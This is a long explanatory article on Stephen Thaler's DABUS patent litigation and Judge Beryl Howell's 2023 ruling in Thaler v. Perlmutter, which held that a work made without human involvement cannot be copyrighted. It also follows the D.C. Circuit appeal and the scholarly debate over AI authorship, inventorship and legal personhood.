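# Judge Beryl Howell's ruling in Thaler v. Perlmutter and the debate over AI legal personhood

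## Thaler's patent applications and the rule that an inventor must be human

In August 2023, U.S. District Judge Beryl Howell held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a picture generated by a machine without human involvement cannot be copyrighted. The plaintiff, Stephen Thaler, is a computer scientist in Missouri who builds AI systems and has asked patent and copyright offices around the world to credit those systems for what they produce. Before Howell ruled, he had lost a similar argument in American patent law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a "matching pattern" in the two disputes. The patent litigation ended first in the United States, and it depends on the same distinctions as the copyright case.

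### Thaler, his lawyer and his machines

Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey in England, argued Thaler's American patent appeal. He also heads the Artificial Inventor Project, which brings pro bono test cases seeking intellectual property rights for things that AI systems make on their own.

Thaler named the "Creativity Machine" as author in his American copyright application and DABUS as inventor in his patent applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit gave the full name of DABUS as "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Science", though other accounts have "Sentience" as the last word. Thaler told the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) that DABUS was a type of "connectionist" AI, meaning one built from artificial neural networks, called a Creativity Machine. On that description, the Creativity Machine is a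 kind of system and DABUS is one example. But in a later European filing, he referred readers to American patent publications on how "DABUS and a Creativity Machine" function, as if they were two things. According to Thyagarajan in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, Thaler also sought copyright in India for the picture from his American application, this time naming DABUS as author. The Copyright Office there rejected the application.

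Thaler says he gave DABUS only general knowledge of the field and did not build it to solve any particular problem. He says the machine both conceived the inventions and recognised them as new, and he argues that a person given the same training would count as the inventor.

### Inventor, owner and legal person

Suppose an engineer at a drug company devises a new molecule. She is the inventor, but the company will usually own the patent. It can do so because it is a legal person, meaning an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. The engineer is a legal person too, but she is a "natural person", or human being. The company is a "juristic person", a non-human one that exists because the law created or recognised it. It can buy, sell and sue over patents, but it cannot be an inventor. American appeal judges confirmed this in 1993 and 2013, long before they considered whether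 software could be one.

Copyright law similarly distinguishes the author of a work from its owner, so a publisher may own the copyright in a book that a novelist wrote. But when a work is "made for hire", American law treats the employer or commissioner as the author from the start. A company can therefore be an author under copyright law, even though it cannot be an inventor under patent law.

Many legal persons cannot be inventors. Thaler wanted courts to accept the reverse, an inventor that is not a legal person. He wanted the patents for himself, as the machine's owner, not for DABUS. "Machines should not own patents," he wrote in a 2019 filing quoted in the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021). His legal team at the Artificial Inventor Project based his claim to the patents on "accession", the old property rule that the owner of a tree owns its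 fruit and the owner of a cow owns her calves.

The analogy is incomplete because the law only has to decide who owns a calf, whereas a patent exists only if a statute grants one, and most patent statutes start from an inventor. Thaler also filed a document in the United States that purported to assign DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself, although by his own account DABUS had no rights it could transfer. The President of the EPO objected to the same contradiction in Europe.

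### *Thaler v. Vidal*

Thaler filed his two American applications in July 2019. The "Fractal Container" is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile of pits and bulges, which lets containers lock together, improves grip and helps heat pass through. The "Neural Flame" is a beacon light that pulses about four times a second in a fractal rhythm to attract attention. He listed DABUS as the sole inventor of both. In place of the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. American law requires a sworn oath or declaration from each inventor, so Thaler supplied one on DABUS's behalf.

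The USPTO treated the applications as incomplete and asked Thaler to name valid inventors. He petitioned against this, then asked for reconsideration, and lost both times. He then sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Both sides agreed to argue from the administrative record, the facts and documents the agency had before it. Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled for the USPTO in 2021.

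The USPTO never disputed Thaler's account of how the inventions came about, so the judges had to accept it. The litigation was about the legal consequences if that account was true. No court in the case examined the machine's ability to invent, although the case is sometimes described as if one had.

On August 5, 2022, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, affirmed the decision. Judge Leonard Stark wrote for the three-judge panel that it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems, because the Patent Act was enough to decide the case. Since 2011 the Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention, or the "individuals" who did so jointly.

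The Patent Act does not define "individual", so Stark turned to *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a different statute. The Court had said that the word ordinarily means a human being, and that courts should read it that way unless something indicates that Congress meant otherwise. It relied partly on the Dictionary Act, a general glossary for federal legislation, which defines "person" to include corporations and other bodies "as well as individuals" and so distinguishes individuals from artificial entities. Thaler therefore needed to find some sign that Congress had used the word differently in the Patent Act.

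Stark found signs of the opposite. In the section on oaths, Congress wrote that an individual must believe "himself or herself" to be the original inventor, and did not add "itself". The oath also requires a belief. The court declined to decide whether an AI system can have beliefs, but observed that nothing in the record showed that one can, and that Thaler had made the statements himself. The pronouns alone would be weak evidence, because legislators in 2011 almost certainly did not have software in mind when they chose them. The court did not need to rely on them much, since the default reading of "individual" had already decided the case.

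Thaler's best textual argument was that another provision of the Patent Act lets "whoever invents" something useful obtain a patent. Stark answered that the same sentence makes the patent subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Congress also used "whoever" for infringers, who can be companies, but that has no bearing on who can invent. Thaler also relied on a provision under which the manner of making an invention does not count against its patentability. The court replied that this provision concerns whether an invention is obvious and cannot override one on who may be an inventor. Thaler further argued that patents on AI output would encourage innovation and disclosure, which the judges called speculative and without a basis in the text.

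The holding is narrow. Congress could change the result by amending a definition, and the opinion does not limit what Congress may do about the legal status of machines. The judges also said they were not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on April 24, 2023 (Managing IP, *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*), which left the ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning.

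### The same machine in other countries

Thaler's team first filed the patent applications in Britain in 2018, and eventually in 18 jurisdictions. The results depended on local statutes, but almost every court that gave reasons concluded that an inventor must be human.

At the EPO, the Legal Board of Appeal held in December 2021 that the inventor must be "a person with legal capacity". Its reasoning differs from the American reasoning because it depends on whether an inventor can hold rights, which matters for arguments about AI personhood. Under the European Patent Convention, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, who can then transfer it, so an inventor that cannot hold a right has nothing to transfer. As a fallback, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the patent as the machine's owner and creator. The board accepted that the duty to name an inventor might not apply if no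 human had invented anything. It still refused him, because an applicant who is not the inventor must have got the right from one, and owning the machine does not transfer the right to him.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in December 2023, holding unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person and that accession does not extend to intangible property such as an invention. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the justices noted that the outcome might have been different had Thaler named himself as the inventor. He then did so in new applications split off from the old ones, on the ground that he had caused the invention to be made. In 2025 the High Court refused to let him claim inventions he had previously credited to DABUS, as The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) reports.

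Thaler's one judicial win on AI inventorship came in Australia, where Justice Beach of the Federal Court held in July 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor. A larger bench of the same court reversed the decision in April 2022, and the High Court declined to hear a further appeal that November.

A week before the Australian win, South Africa had granted a patent that names DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner. People who argue that some country recognises AI inventors usually cite this grant, but it is weak evidence because South Africa does not examine the substance of patent applications. The Artificial Inventor Project replies that officials there do check formalities, including the inventor's name. That is true, but passing this check shows only that an official accepted the form. The office made no ruling on what "inventor" means in South African law. Mishcon de Reya also attributed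 the acceptance to the country's basic formal requirements. When Thaler raised the grant in the United States, the Federal Circuit dismissed it in two sentences because the South African office had not been interpreting the American Patent Act.

The Project also lists Germany and Switzerland among its successes, but although Thaler succeeded there as an applicant, neither country accepted DABUS as an inventor. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25* (2026) summarises both rulings. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that the inventor must be a natural person, but that a human contribution which significantly influenced the overall result is enough, whatever its type or intensity. It found an added note that Thaler had induced DABUS to generate the invention legally irrelevant. In June 2025 a Swiss court accepted Thaler as inventor because he had at least helped to supply data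 and train the system, and had recognised that its output was a patentable invention.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Thaler lost *T 0528/25*, which was decided on February 5, 2026. He had put his own name on the EPO's inventor form and attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention, and the board found that together these did not clearly designate an inventor. But it accepted that a person who makes a causal contribution to an AI-generated invention can be its inventor. By the Artificial Inventor Project's own count, Thaler had no appeal left in eight jurisdictions by March 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EPO and Japan. Appeals continued in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, New Zealand and China, and applications awaited examination in India and Singapore.

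*Thaler v. Vidal* left open how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted invention to be its inventor, and the US debate has moved to that question. In February 2024 the USPTO answered it by borrowing the *Pannu* factors, a test for joint inventors that requires, among other things, a significant contribution to the invention. The agency withdrew that approach on November 28, 2025, in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. It reasoned that an AI system is not a person, so one human working with AI raises no question of joint inventorship. It treats AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas. The human must meet the ordinary test of "conception", which means having in mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

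For a lone inventor this could be the harder test in theory, since the whole conception has to be human. In practice the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to a change of administration rather than a change in the law, and say that the office is steering examiners towards granting patents. Examiners must still reject any application that lists an AI system, such as DABUS, as an inventor. The office also will not accept a priority claim, which would give a US application the earlier filing date of a foreign one, if the foreign application names only an AI as inventor, as the South African one does.

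The guidance does not bind courts, and judges had yet to rule on its approach as of November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news item on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue that no human invented what the patent covers. A case about fencing has made that threat more serious. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit held in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a patent naming the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct it, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reported. The company had left out a Chinese inventor and might have saved the patents if it had found him. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in an alert reprinted by Mondaq as *Who Invented That?*, points out that an owner whose invention came entirely from AI would have nobody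 to add.

Nixon Peabody advises making sure that every claim in a patent has a human inventor, and keeping the prompts. Giving an AI system the genetic data of particular cancer patients and telling it to find what meets set conditions is good evidence of human conception, but asking it to find any possible treatment in all the cancer data is poor evidence unless a person did creative selection or testing afterwards. Courts have given owners little other guidance. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, note that most courts in the DABUS cases never considered joint inventorship between a human and an AI. They propose that companies, universities and patent offices create the missing case law through an organised set of test cases.

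## Judge Howell's ruling of August 2023

Thaler's copyright case went to Judge Beryl Howell, who joined the federal district court in Washington in 2010 and was its chief judge from 2016 to 2023 (Federal Judicial Center, *Howell, Beryl Alaine*). She had earlier spent ten years on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, where her work included the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (Leahy 2010, *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy*), and had also lobbied for the recording industry (American Law Institute, *The Hon. Beryl A. Howell*). She does not appear to have spoken publicly about the case outside her opinion.

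### The application and the administrative record

Thaler applied to register the picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, on November 3, 2018, according to the agency decision reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*. He named the Creativity Machine as author and himself as claimant, the person to whom the copyright should belong. To explain on the form how the copyright had passed to him, he wrote "ownership of the machine". He added a note that an algorithm had created the work autonomously and that he was claiming it as a work made for hire.

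The Copyright Office refused to register the picture in August 2019 because it had no human author. Thaler asked the office to reconsider. He agreed that the picture "lack[ed] traditional human authorship" but argued that the office should accept an AI system as an author and give the copyright to the system's owner. The office refused again in March 2020. IPWatchdog (2022), a trade news site, reported that the office's Review Board, the last stage of appeal inside the agency, upheld the refusal on February 14, 2022. In June 2022 Thaler sued the office and its director, Shira Perlmutter, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the same statute he had used against the patent office.

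Thaler changed his account in court. His brief said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work", and that he controlled the AI entirely. If so, he might have been the picture's author, as a photographer is the author of a photograph. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Howell (2023) refused to consider this version because she was confined to the administrative record, in which Thaler had told the Copyright Office three times that the machine worked alone. She wrote that "Plaintiff's effort to update and modify the facts" came too late.

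The rule is fair, since otherwise an applicant could win by showing that an agency had been wrong about facts it never saw. But it means the ruling does not address what Thaler actually did at his computer. Howell treated the picture as made without human help because Thaler had chosen to bring the case on that basis.

She also declined to decide who would own the copyright. Thaler had offered several theories, including the property argument he used for his patents and the rules on work made for hire. Howell replied that these put "the cart before the horse". Under American law, a copyright arises when someone creates a qualifying work. Registration only confirms it, although an owner normally needs to register before suing for infringement. If no copyright arose when the machine produced the picture, Thaler had nothing to inherit, buy or claim as an employer. This objection was more basic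 than the European Patent Office's, which was that a machine could not pass on a right.

### From "author" to "human being"

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" but does not define "author". Howell consulted dictionaries, which define an author as the source of an intellectual or creative work, or as the creator of an artistic one. She concluded that a work needs an originator with "the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor", and that this originator must be human.

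She described the requirement as following from the "plain text" of the Act, but the dictionary definitions she cited do not establish it. Neither definition mentions human beings, and someone who thinks the Creativity Machine does creative work could accept both. Howell concedes this in her next sentence, where she writes that authorship is "presumptively" human because of "centuries of settled understanding". Her argument therefore depends mostly on the history and the precedents.

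Howell began with the Constitution, which lets Congress grant authors and inventors exclusive rights for a limited time to promote "the progress of science and useful arts". James Madison had defended this power by arguing that the public good coincides with the claims of individuals. Howell inferred from this that American copyright was always meant to encourage people to create. She wrote that non-human actors "need no incentivization" and that copyright was therefore not designed to cover them.

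The obvious objection is that Thaler wanted the copyright for himself, not as a reward for the machine, and owning its output might well lead him to build more machines or publish more pictures. Companies are non-human too, and they spend a great deal of money because of copyright. Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, made a version of this objection as soon as the ruling came out. In a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *DC Court Says No Copyright Registration for Works Created by Generative AI*, he said that the public is the main beneficiary of copyright and gains from new works "regardless of how they are created". Abbott and Lamoureux (2024) developed the point on appeal in *Appellant's Opening Brief*, noting that the Supreme Court has often called rewards for authors a means of getting works to the public.

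This objection succeeds against Howell's sentence about non-human actors. The fact that a machine needs no incentive is no reason to deny one to its owner. But the objection does not show that Congress has decided to reward owners, or that it should. Isabella Yuan, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes in *AI, Copyright Law, and Work-Made-For-Hire* that copyright in machine-made work could draw investment into AI, but that a market full of such work could also leave human creators with less reason to create. Justin Hughes, a law professor, said in a lecture published as *Intellectual Property and the Creatures of Generative AI* (2025) that the existing rule gives people who use AI a reason to keep a human involved in editing and adopting the result. Weighing these effects is a job for a legislature, and Howell did not attempt it.

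### "Person" in the 1909 Act

Howell next considered the Copyright Act of 1909, which provided that a "person" could "secure copyright for his work". She took this to mean that the 1909 Act was "unambiguously limited to the works of human creators", and found no sign that Congress had wanted to change the rule when it passed the present Act in 1976.

This is the weakest step in the opinion. Companies are also legal persons, and they routinely secured copyrights under the 1909 Act, which defined "author" to include the employer when a work was made for hire. Abbott and Lamoureux object that "Corporations have been authors for over a hundred years." The Federal Circuit's patent ruling makes the problem clearer because it relied on the contrast between "individual" and the broader word "person".

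A better argument supports Howell's conclusion, though she did not make it here. The law treats a company as the author of a work made for hire, but an employee still wrote the manual or drew the cartoon. The long history of corporate authorship therefore shows that a legal author need not be human, but not that a work can have a copyright when no human created any of it. The word "person" does not help settle whether it can, because it concerns who may claim a copyright and has little to do with how the work came to exist.

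Howell also relied on a House committee report on the 1976 Act, which said that Congress was carrying over the earlier standard "without change". But the committee meant the standard for originality, which asks whether a work owes enough to its author to deserve protection. Courts had developed that standard in disputes between people. The report is good evidence that Congress did not intend to recognize machines as authors in 1976, but it does little to show that Congress had considered and excluded them.

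### The photograph, the spirits, the garden and the monkey

Howell found firmer support in the Supreme Court's 1884 decision in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company that copied the portrait argued that a photograph was only a mechanical reproduction of whatever was in front of the camera. The Court held that the photograph was Sarony's intellectual creation, and that he was its author, because he had formed a "mental conception" of the picture and carried it out by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light.

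Howell read the case as allowing copyright to cover works made with a new technology, but only when a person uses that technology to carry out a creative idea. She found the same assumption in two later Supreme Court cases. *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) refers to an author's "tangible expression of his ideas", and *Goldstein v. California* (1973) calls an author an originator.

None of those cases involved a work without a human creator. Abbott and Lamoureux therefore dismiss the authorities against Thaler as "dicta", remarks unnecessary to a court's decision, from a time before machines could create. That description doesn't quite fit *Sarony*. The lithographers had argued that the camera produced the picture, so the Court had to explain what the photographer contributed, and he won because of that contribution. Still, the Court's finding in 1884 that human creativity was enough for a copyright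 does not quite establish that nothing else could ever be enough.

Howell then turned to cases in which people attributed texts to spirits. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the Ninth Circuit considered a book that both sides attributed to celestial beings. It found the book copyrightable because people had chosen the questions for the beings and had selected and arranged the answers. The court remarked that copyright law was not intended to protect the creations of the divine. In *Oliver v. St. Germain Foundation* (1941), the plaintiff said he had taken down letters from a spirit called Phylos the Thibetan. He lost because the defendant had used the same spiritual subject matter without copying his style or arrangement.

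The third spirit case supports Howell less than she suggests. Helen Schucman filled nearly thirty notebooks with words that she believed a voice was dictating to her, and then revised them with two colleagues. In *Penguin Books v. New Christian Church of Full Endeavor* (2000), a New York judge held that this editing was creative enough for a copyright, and Howell cites the case for that holding. She leaves out the judge's second reason, which was that, as a matter of law, dictation from a non-human source should not prevent a copyright. On that reasoning, a person could be the author of words that she did not think up. This would not have helped Thaler, who told the Copyright Office that he had played no part in making the picture, but it does make the case law less uniform than Howell says.

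In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit refused to recognise a copyright in a wildflower garden, saying that authors must be human and that the garden owed its form to nature. This case may matter more to people who use AI than to Thaler. A person had planned the garden and initially arranged the plants, and the court still held that what grew there was not his work of authorship. An artist who types a short prompt and accepts whatever comes back could face the same argument.

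The last case was *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), about a crested macaque that took photographs of itself. An animal rights group sued on the monkey's behalf. The Ninth Circuit held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act, but did not decide whether the photographs had a copyright. Howell acknowledged this. She relied instead on the Ninth Circuit's observation that the Act refers to an author's "children", "widow" and "widower", which implies that authors are human. Companies are again a problem for this argument, because they have no children or widows but own copyrights and regularly sue over them.

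These precedents are harder to dismiss together than individually, when most are open to the objection that the court was deciding something else. They come from different courts over more than a century, all of which looked for a human contribution or assumed there was one. Thaler could not name a case in which a court had recognised copyright in a work that originated with a non-human.

### The two footnotes on personhood

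The opinion does not discuss whether an AI system could be a legal person. The nearest it comes is in two footnotes.

In footnote 2, attached to her statement that an author must be human, Howell notes that some people have asked whether sentient non-humans could be "persons" under the Copyright Act. She calls this "fun conjecture for academics", a phrase from a 2021 article by Hughes. She says the question helps to show what copyright is for, but that going into it would be "an unnecessary detour". She also repeats Hughes's joke that if refugees from an intergalactic war ever get asylum in Iceland, copyright law will be the least of our problems.

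In the same passage as the joke, Hughes wrote that he was confident American law would treat such aliens as authors once they were citizens of a country in the main copyright treaty. He also guessed that, if an AI were ever sentient enough to demand civil rights, "person" in copyright law would not be limited to our species. Readers who stop at the joke may miss this and think he agreed with Howell's rule. He was criticizing the American Law Institute's draft *Restatement of Copyright*, a summary of the law for judges and lawyers, which he thought had no need to discuss non-human authors. (The Institute lists Howell among the participants in that project.) In his November 2023 lecture, Hughes accepted that the Copyright Office's position fitted the case law, but warned that insisting on a "human being" might prove "unnecessarily constraining" if machines become sentient. He noted that he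 had raised this concern in the article Howell quoted.

In footnote 2, Howell sets aside the question of sentient machines without answering it. This is hard to reconcile with the rule in the main text, which has no exception for sentience. The most likely explanation is that she did not think she had to reconcile them. The motions before her concerned only a work made without human involvement, and she could decide them without knowing whether the Creativity Machine had an inner life.

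Footnote 3 deals with Thaler's claim that the picture was a work made for hire. Howell had already rejected that claim because there was no copyright for an employer to own, but she added that it also fails under the terms of the statute. One kind of work made for hire is work that an employee prepares in the course of "his or her employment", and she took the pronouns to mean that employees are human. The other kind is a commissioned work, which the parties must agree to in a signed document. That requires "a meeting of the minds", which she thought "not possible with a non-human entity". The Review Board had similarly reasoned in 2022 that a machine cannot enter into a binding contract.

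The part about contracts cannot be right as written, because companies are non-human entities and constantly sign contracts through people who act for them. Howell presumably meant an entity that is not a legal person, as is true of every AI system today. If so, a legislature could remove the obstacle by making some AI systems legal persons. The part about employees would be harder to get around, since a company is a legal person and still does not become somebody's employee in the ordinary sense. Her main objection would remain even if the Creativity Machine could sign a contract or be an employee, because the picture would still have no copyright unless Congress also dropped the human authorship requirement.

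### A harder text than the patent statute

Howell's opinion never cites *Thaler v. Vidal*, which was decided a year earlier and involved the same plaintiff and lead lawyer. The name Vidal appears once, in a reference to a letter from two senators asking Kathi Vidal, then head of the patent office, for a national commission on AI.

The patent ruling would have been of limited use to Howell, because it turned largely on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual". The Copyright Act has no such definition of "author", and she could not simply read the word as "individual", because companies can be authors. She had to show that a human must create the work even though its legal author need not be human. Her opinion assumes this distinction without stating it, which is why the arguments from "person" and from incentives face difficulties.

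Both courts took Thaler's account of his machine as given and drew on the statute's pronouns. Howell also looked to the Constitution for the purpose of copyright, but she did not hold that it bars Congress from protecting machine-made work. The appeals court later based its decision on the statute and left the constitutional question open, as Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes.

### What she decided

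Howell held that the Copyright Office acted lawfully when it refused to register a work "created absent any human involvement", because such a work has no copyright under the Copyright Act. *District Court Confirms ‘Human Authorship’ Requirement, Sets Copyright Boundary for AI-Generated Works* (2023), a client note from the law firm Cooley, called the ruling the first federal decision of its kind. Some news reports made the ruling sound broader. IPWatchdog's headline referred to works "created by generative AI", which could include a picture that an artist spent days directing and revising.

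Howell left open how copyright applies to works that people make with AI. Artists are putting AI "in their toolbox", she wrote, and as the distance grows between a person's creativity and the finished work, courts will face "challenging questions". She listed four: how much a person must contribute to count as the author of an AI-generated work, how much of the resulting image the copyright would cover, how to judge originality when a system may have learned from unknown earlier works, and how copyright can best encourage creative work that uses AI. Thaler's case, she said, was "not nearly so complex". Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, announced that he would appeal.

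## The appeal and the arguments over AI authorship

On March 18, 2025, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld Howell's ruling. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion kept the human authorship requirement and agreed that Thaler had given up any claim to be the picture's author himself. He had contested that last finding in a single sentence of his opening brief, which the judges thought was too little to preserve the argument.

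Howell had relied on the purpose of the Constitution's copyright clause, the 1909 Act and a line of older cases, but Millett rested the decision on the present Copyright Act. She declined to decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, as the Copyright Office had argued. Unless it does, Congress can use its copyright power to amend the Act to protect pictures that a machine makes by itself.

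### What the Copyright Act assumes about authors

Congress never defined "author", so Millett looked at what the rest of the Act takes for granted about one. She found seven signs that authors are human:

- A copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, so the author has to be able to own property.
- It usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, a widow, widower, children or grandchildren inherit the power to cancel certain transfers of the copyright.
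- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- Unpublished works qualify whatever the author's nationality or domicile, which suggests that authors have both.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," Millett wrote.
- Wherever Congress mentioned machines or computer programs, it treated them as tools that people own, use and repair.

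Several of these provisions fit companies as well as people. A company owns property, signs documents through its officers and has a home country, so those provisions suggest only that an author must be a legal person. The references to a lifespan and heirs do point to human beings, but a company can be the author of a work made for hire, which is as much a problem for this argument as it was for Howell's. Congress gave such works a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

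Millett went further on the question of machine minds than the Federal Circuit, which had declined to say whether an AI system can have beliefs. She had no more evidence on the subject than that court did, but she did not need to know what machines can do now because she was asking what Congress assumed in 1976.

She argued that the Act "taken as a whole" makes the most sense if authors are human. No single provision states a necessary condition for authorship, she wrote, and an author need not have children, a domicile or a conventional signature.

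Millett's most interesting example is coverture, the doctrine under which married women in nineteenth-century America could not own copyrights. Their books were still copyrighted, with somebody else as the rights-holder. In *Belford v. Scribner* (1892), the Supreme Court recognised a Mrs Terhune as an author although, as a married woman, she could not own property. This seems to contradict Millett's statement a few paragraphs earlier that an entity unable to own property "cannot be an author under the statute". The two passages are consistent only if she meant the ability to own property as a clue to who can be an author, rather than a requirement.

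The example also partly supports Thaler, who has always wanted an author that owns nothing and a separate rights-holder, an arrangement American law once had. But Mrs Terhune's incapacity came from marriage law, and she was a human who had written a book. Her case shows that a person can be an author without being able to own the copyright, which doesn't support authorship by something that isn't a person.

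Millett then considered officials' views in the years before the Act. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the "crucial question" about computer-made works was whether they were basically the work of humans, with the computer as an assisting instrument. In 1973 the Office wrote into its manual that a work must owe its origin to a human agent. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded that a computer is "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. Millett inferred that Congress had used "author" in this settled sense.

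The commission published that conclusion in 1978, two years after the Act, so for the earlier period Millett relied on summaries of its meetings, in which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author. Thaler later objected that Congress's silence proves nothing, and that since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. But Millett did not defer to the Office. She interpreted the Act herself and used the Office's practice as evidence of what "author" meant at the time. Thaler's objection about silence is stronger, because the Office had not yet had to defend its rule in a dispute over a machine's work.

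### "Considered the author"

Thaler's best argument was that companies are authors, and Howell never properly answered it. Millett did, by pointing to the word "considered" in the Act's provision that the employer in a work made for hire "is considered the author". If Congress had thought a company could actually be an author, she reasoned, it would have written that the employer "is" the author. A human creates the work, and the law immediately passes authorship to the employer. The same reasoning defeated Thaler's claim to be the Creativity Machine's employer, because a work made for hire must still be a work of authorship, originally created by a human.

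In his *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed at the Supreme Court in February 2026, Thaler cited two definitions in the Copyright Act to argue that an author need not be a natural person. The definition of a "United States work" refers to authors that are "legal entities with headquarters in the United States". The Act also defines an "anonymous work" as one whose copies identify "no natural person" as author. The patent scholar Dennis Crouch (2026), in *"Anonymous Work" and the AI Author Fight*, called the second definition a textual puzzle, because Congress would seem to have had no need to specify a natural person if every author is one.

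These definitions weaken Millett's argument from the word "considered", because they show Congress referring casually to non-human authors, but they weaken her conclusion much less. Everyone agrees that companies can be authors in law, so it is unsurprising that a definition covers them. A pamphlet with no name on it is anonymous even though a person wrote it. Thaler needed a definition that describes a work no human created, and neither of these does.

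### Machine authors and human owners

Thaler and his supporters wanted the law to accept a machine as an author, or at least not to require a human one, and then to give the copyright to a person. None of them asked for the Creativity Machine to own anything, and their position does not depend on making it a legal person. They do have to explain how a person comes to own the copyright and what anyone gains by calling the machine an author.

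In *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016), the American law professor James Grimmelmann argued that calling a program an author does no practical good if somebody else ends up with the copyright. He also thought computer-generated works posed no special problem, because people have long made art with tools, fixed procedures and chance, and a court can ask which people did the creative work.

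Abbott answers that attribution should be honest. He argued in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that a person who takes credit for a machine's work does not wrong the machine but devalues the achievements of people who do their own work. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* of October 2025, Thaler stressed that he had been open about how the picture was made. An applicant who did not disclose this might well have obtained a registration.

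That is a real drawback of the present rule, but naming machines as authors is not the only remedy. The Copyright Office already tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material and disclaim it, so the public record can be accurate without listing a machine as an author. But applicants lose protection for the material they disclaim, which gives them a reason to hide their use of AI. Recognising the machine as an author would remove that reason only if a copyright came with it. The argument from honesty therefore depends on whether AI-generated works should have copyright.

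One of Thaler's two arguments for owning the copyright was that the work was made for hire. He argued that the machine could be an "employee" for copyright purposes only, because a federal appeals court had held in 2021 that the word can mean different things in copyright and labour law. *Academics Back IP Rights for Generated Art at High Court* (2025), a notice from Marshall Gerstein, the law firm that represented the professors supporting him, adds that the work-for-hire approach would settle who is accountable for the work as well as who is its author. The government replied, much as Howell had, that a machine cannot be an employee or sign an agreement. Thaler also weakened his own argument, because he had to stress his total control over the machine to look like an employer, and that control made the machine look more like a tool.

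Thaler also relied on accession, the rule he had used in his patent cases, under which the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) points out that Congress separated ownership of an object from ownership of the copyright in it. If the Creativity Machine had painted on canvas, Thaler might own the canvas, but that would not give him the copyright. His petition cites a sixth-century Irish king who ruled that "to every cow belongs her calf, therefore to every book belongs its copy". Modern copyright law is close to the opposite, since buying a book does not include the right to copy it.

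The law professors who supported Thaler made a different argument. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, who has taught at Fordham, led the group, which included Lawrence Lessig of Harvard. Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Brief of Legal Professors*, urged the D.C. Circuit to give the copyright to whoever did the "lion's share" of the work. They said this was Thaler, who had both designed and used the machine. They took the test from two cases about whether a program's maker or its user can claim what it produces. In one, *Rearden v. Disney* (2018), Disney had fed an actor's facial expressions into software to make a film of *Beauty and the Beast*.

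Such a test can determine which of two contributors is the author, but it does not help when nobody claims a creative role, and Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. If the professors were right about what he did, Thaler was an ordinary human author and did not need the machine to count as an author.

In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo argue that an author conceives a work and then carries it out, personally or through something she controls. In their view, the question is whether the machine's builder or its user did enough to count as the author, not whether the machine is the author. Sometimes neither did enough, and the work is "authorless". Thaler's picture, as he described it to the Office, fits that category.

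Ginsburg and Budiardjo described the machines of their day as faithful agents of the people who build or use them. That description fits the AI agents of 2026 less well. But a more independent machine also makes it harder for any person to claim the work, so their test would leave more output without an author, unless one accepts that the machine itself conceives things.

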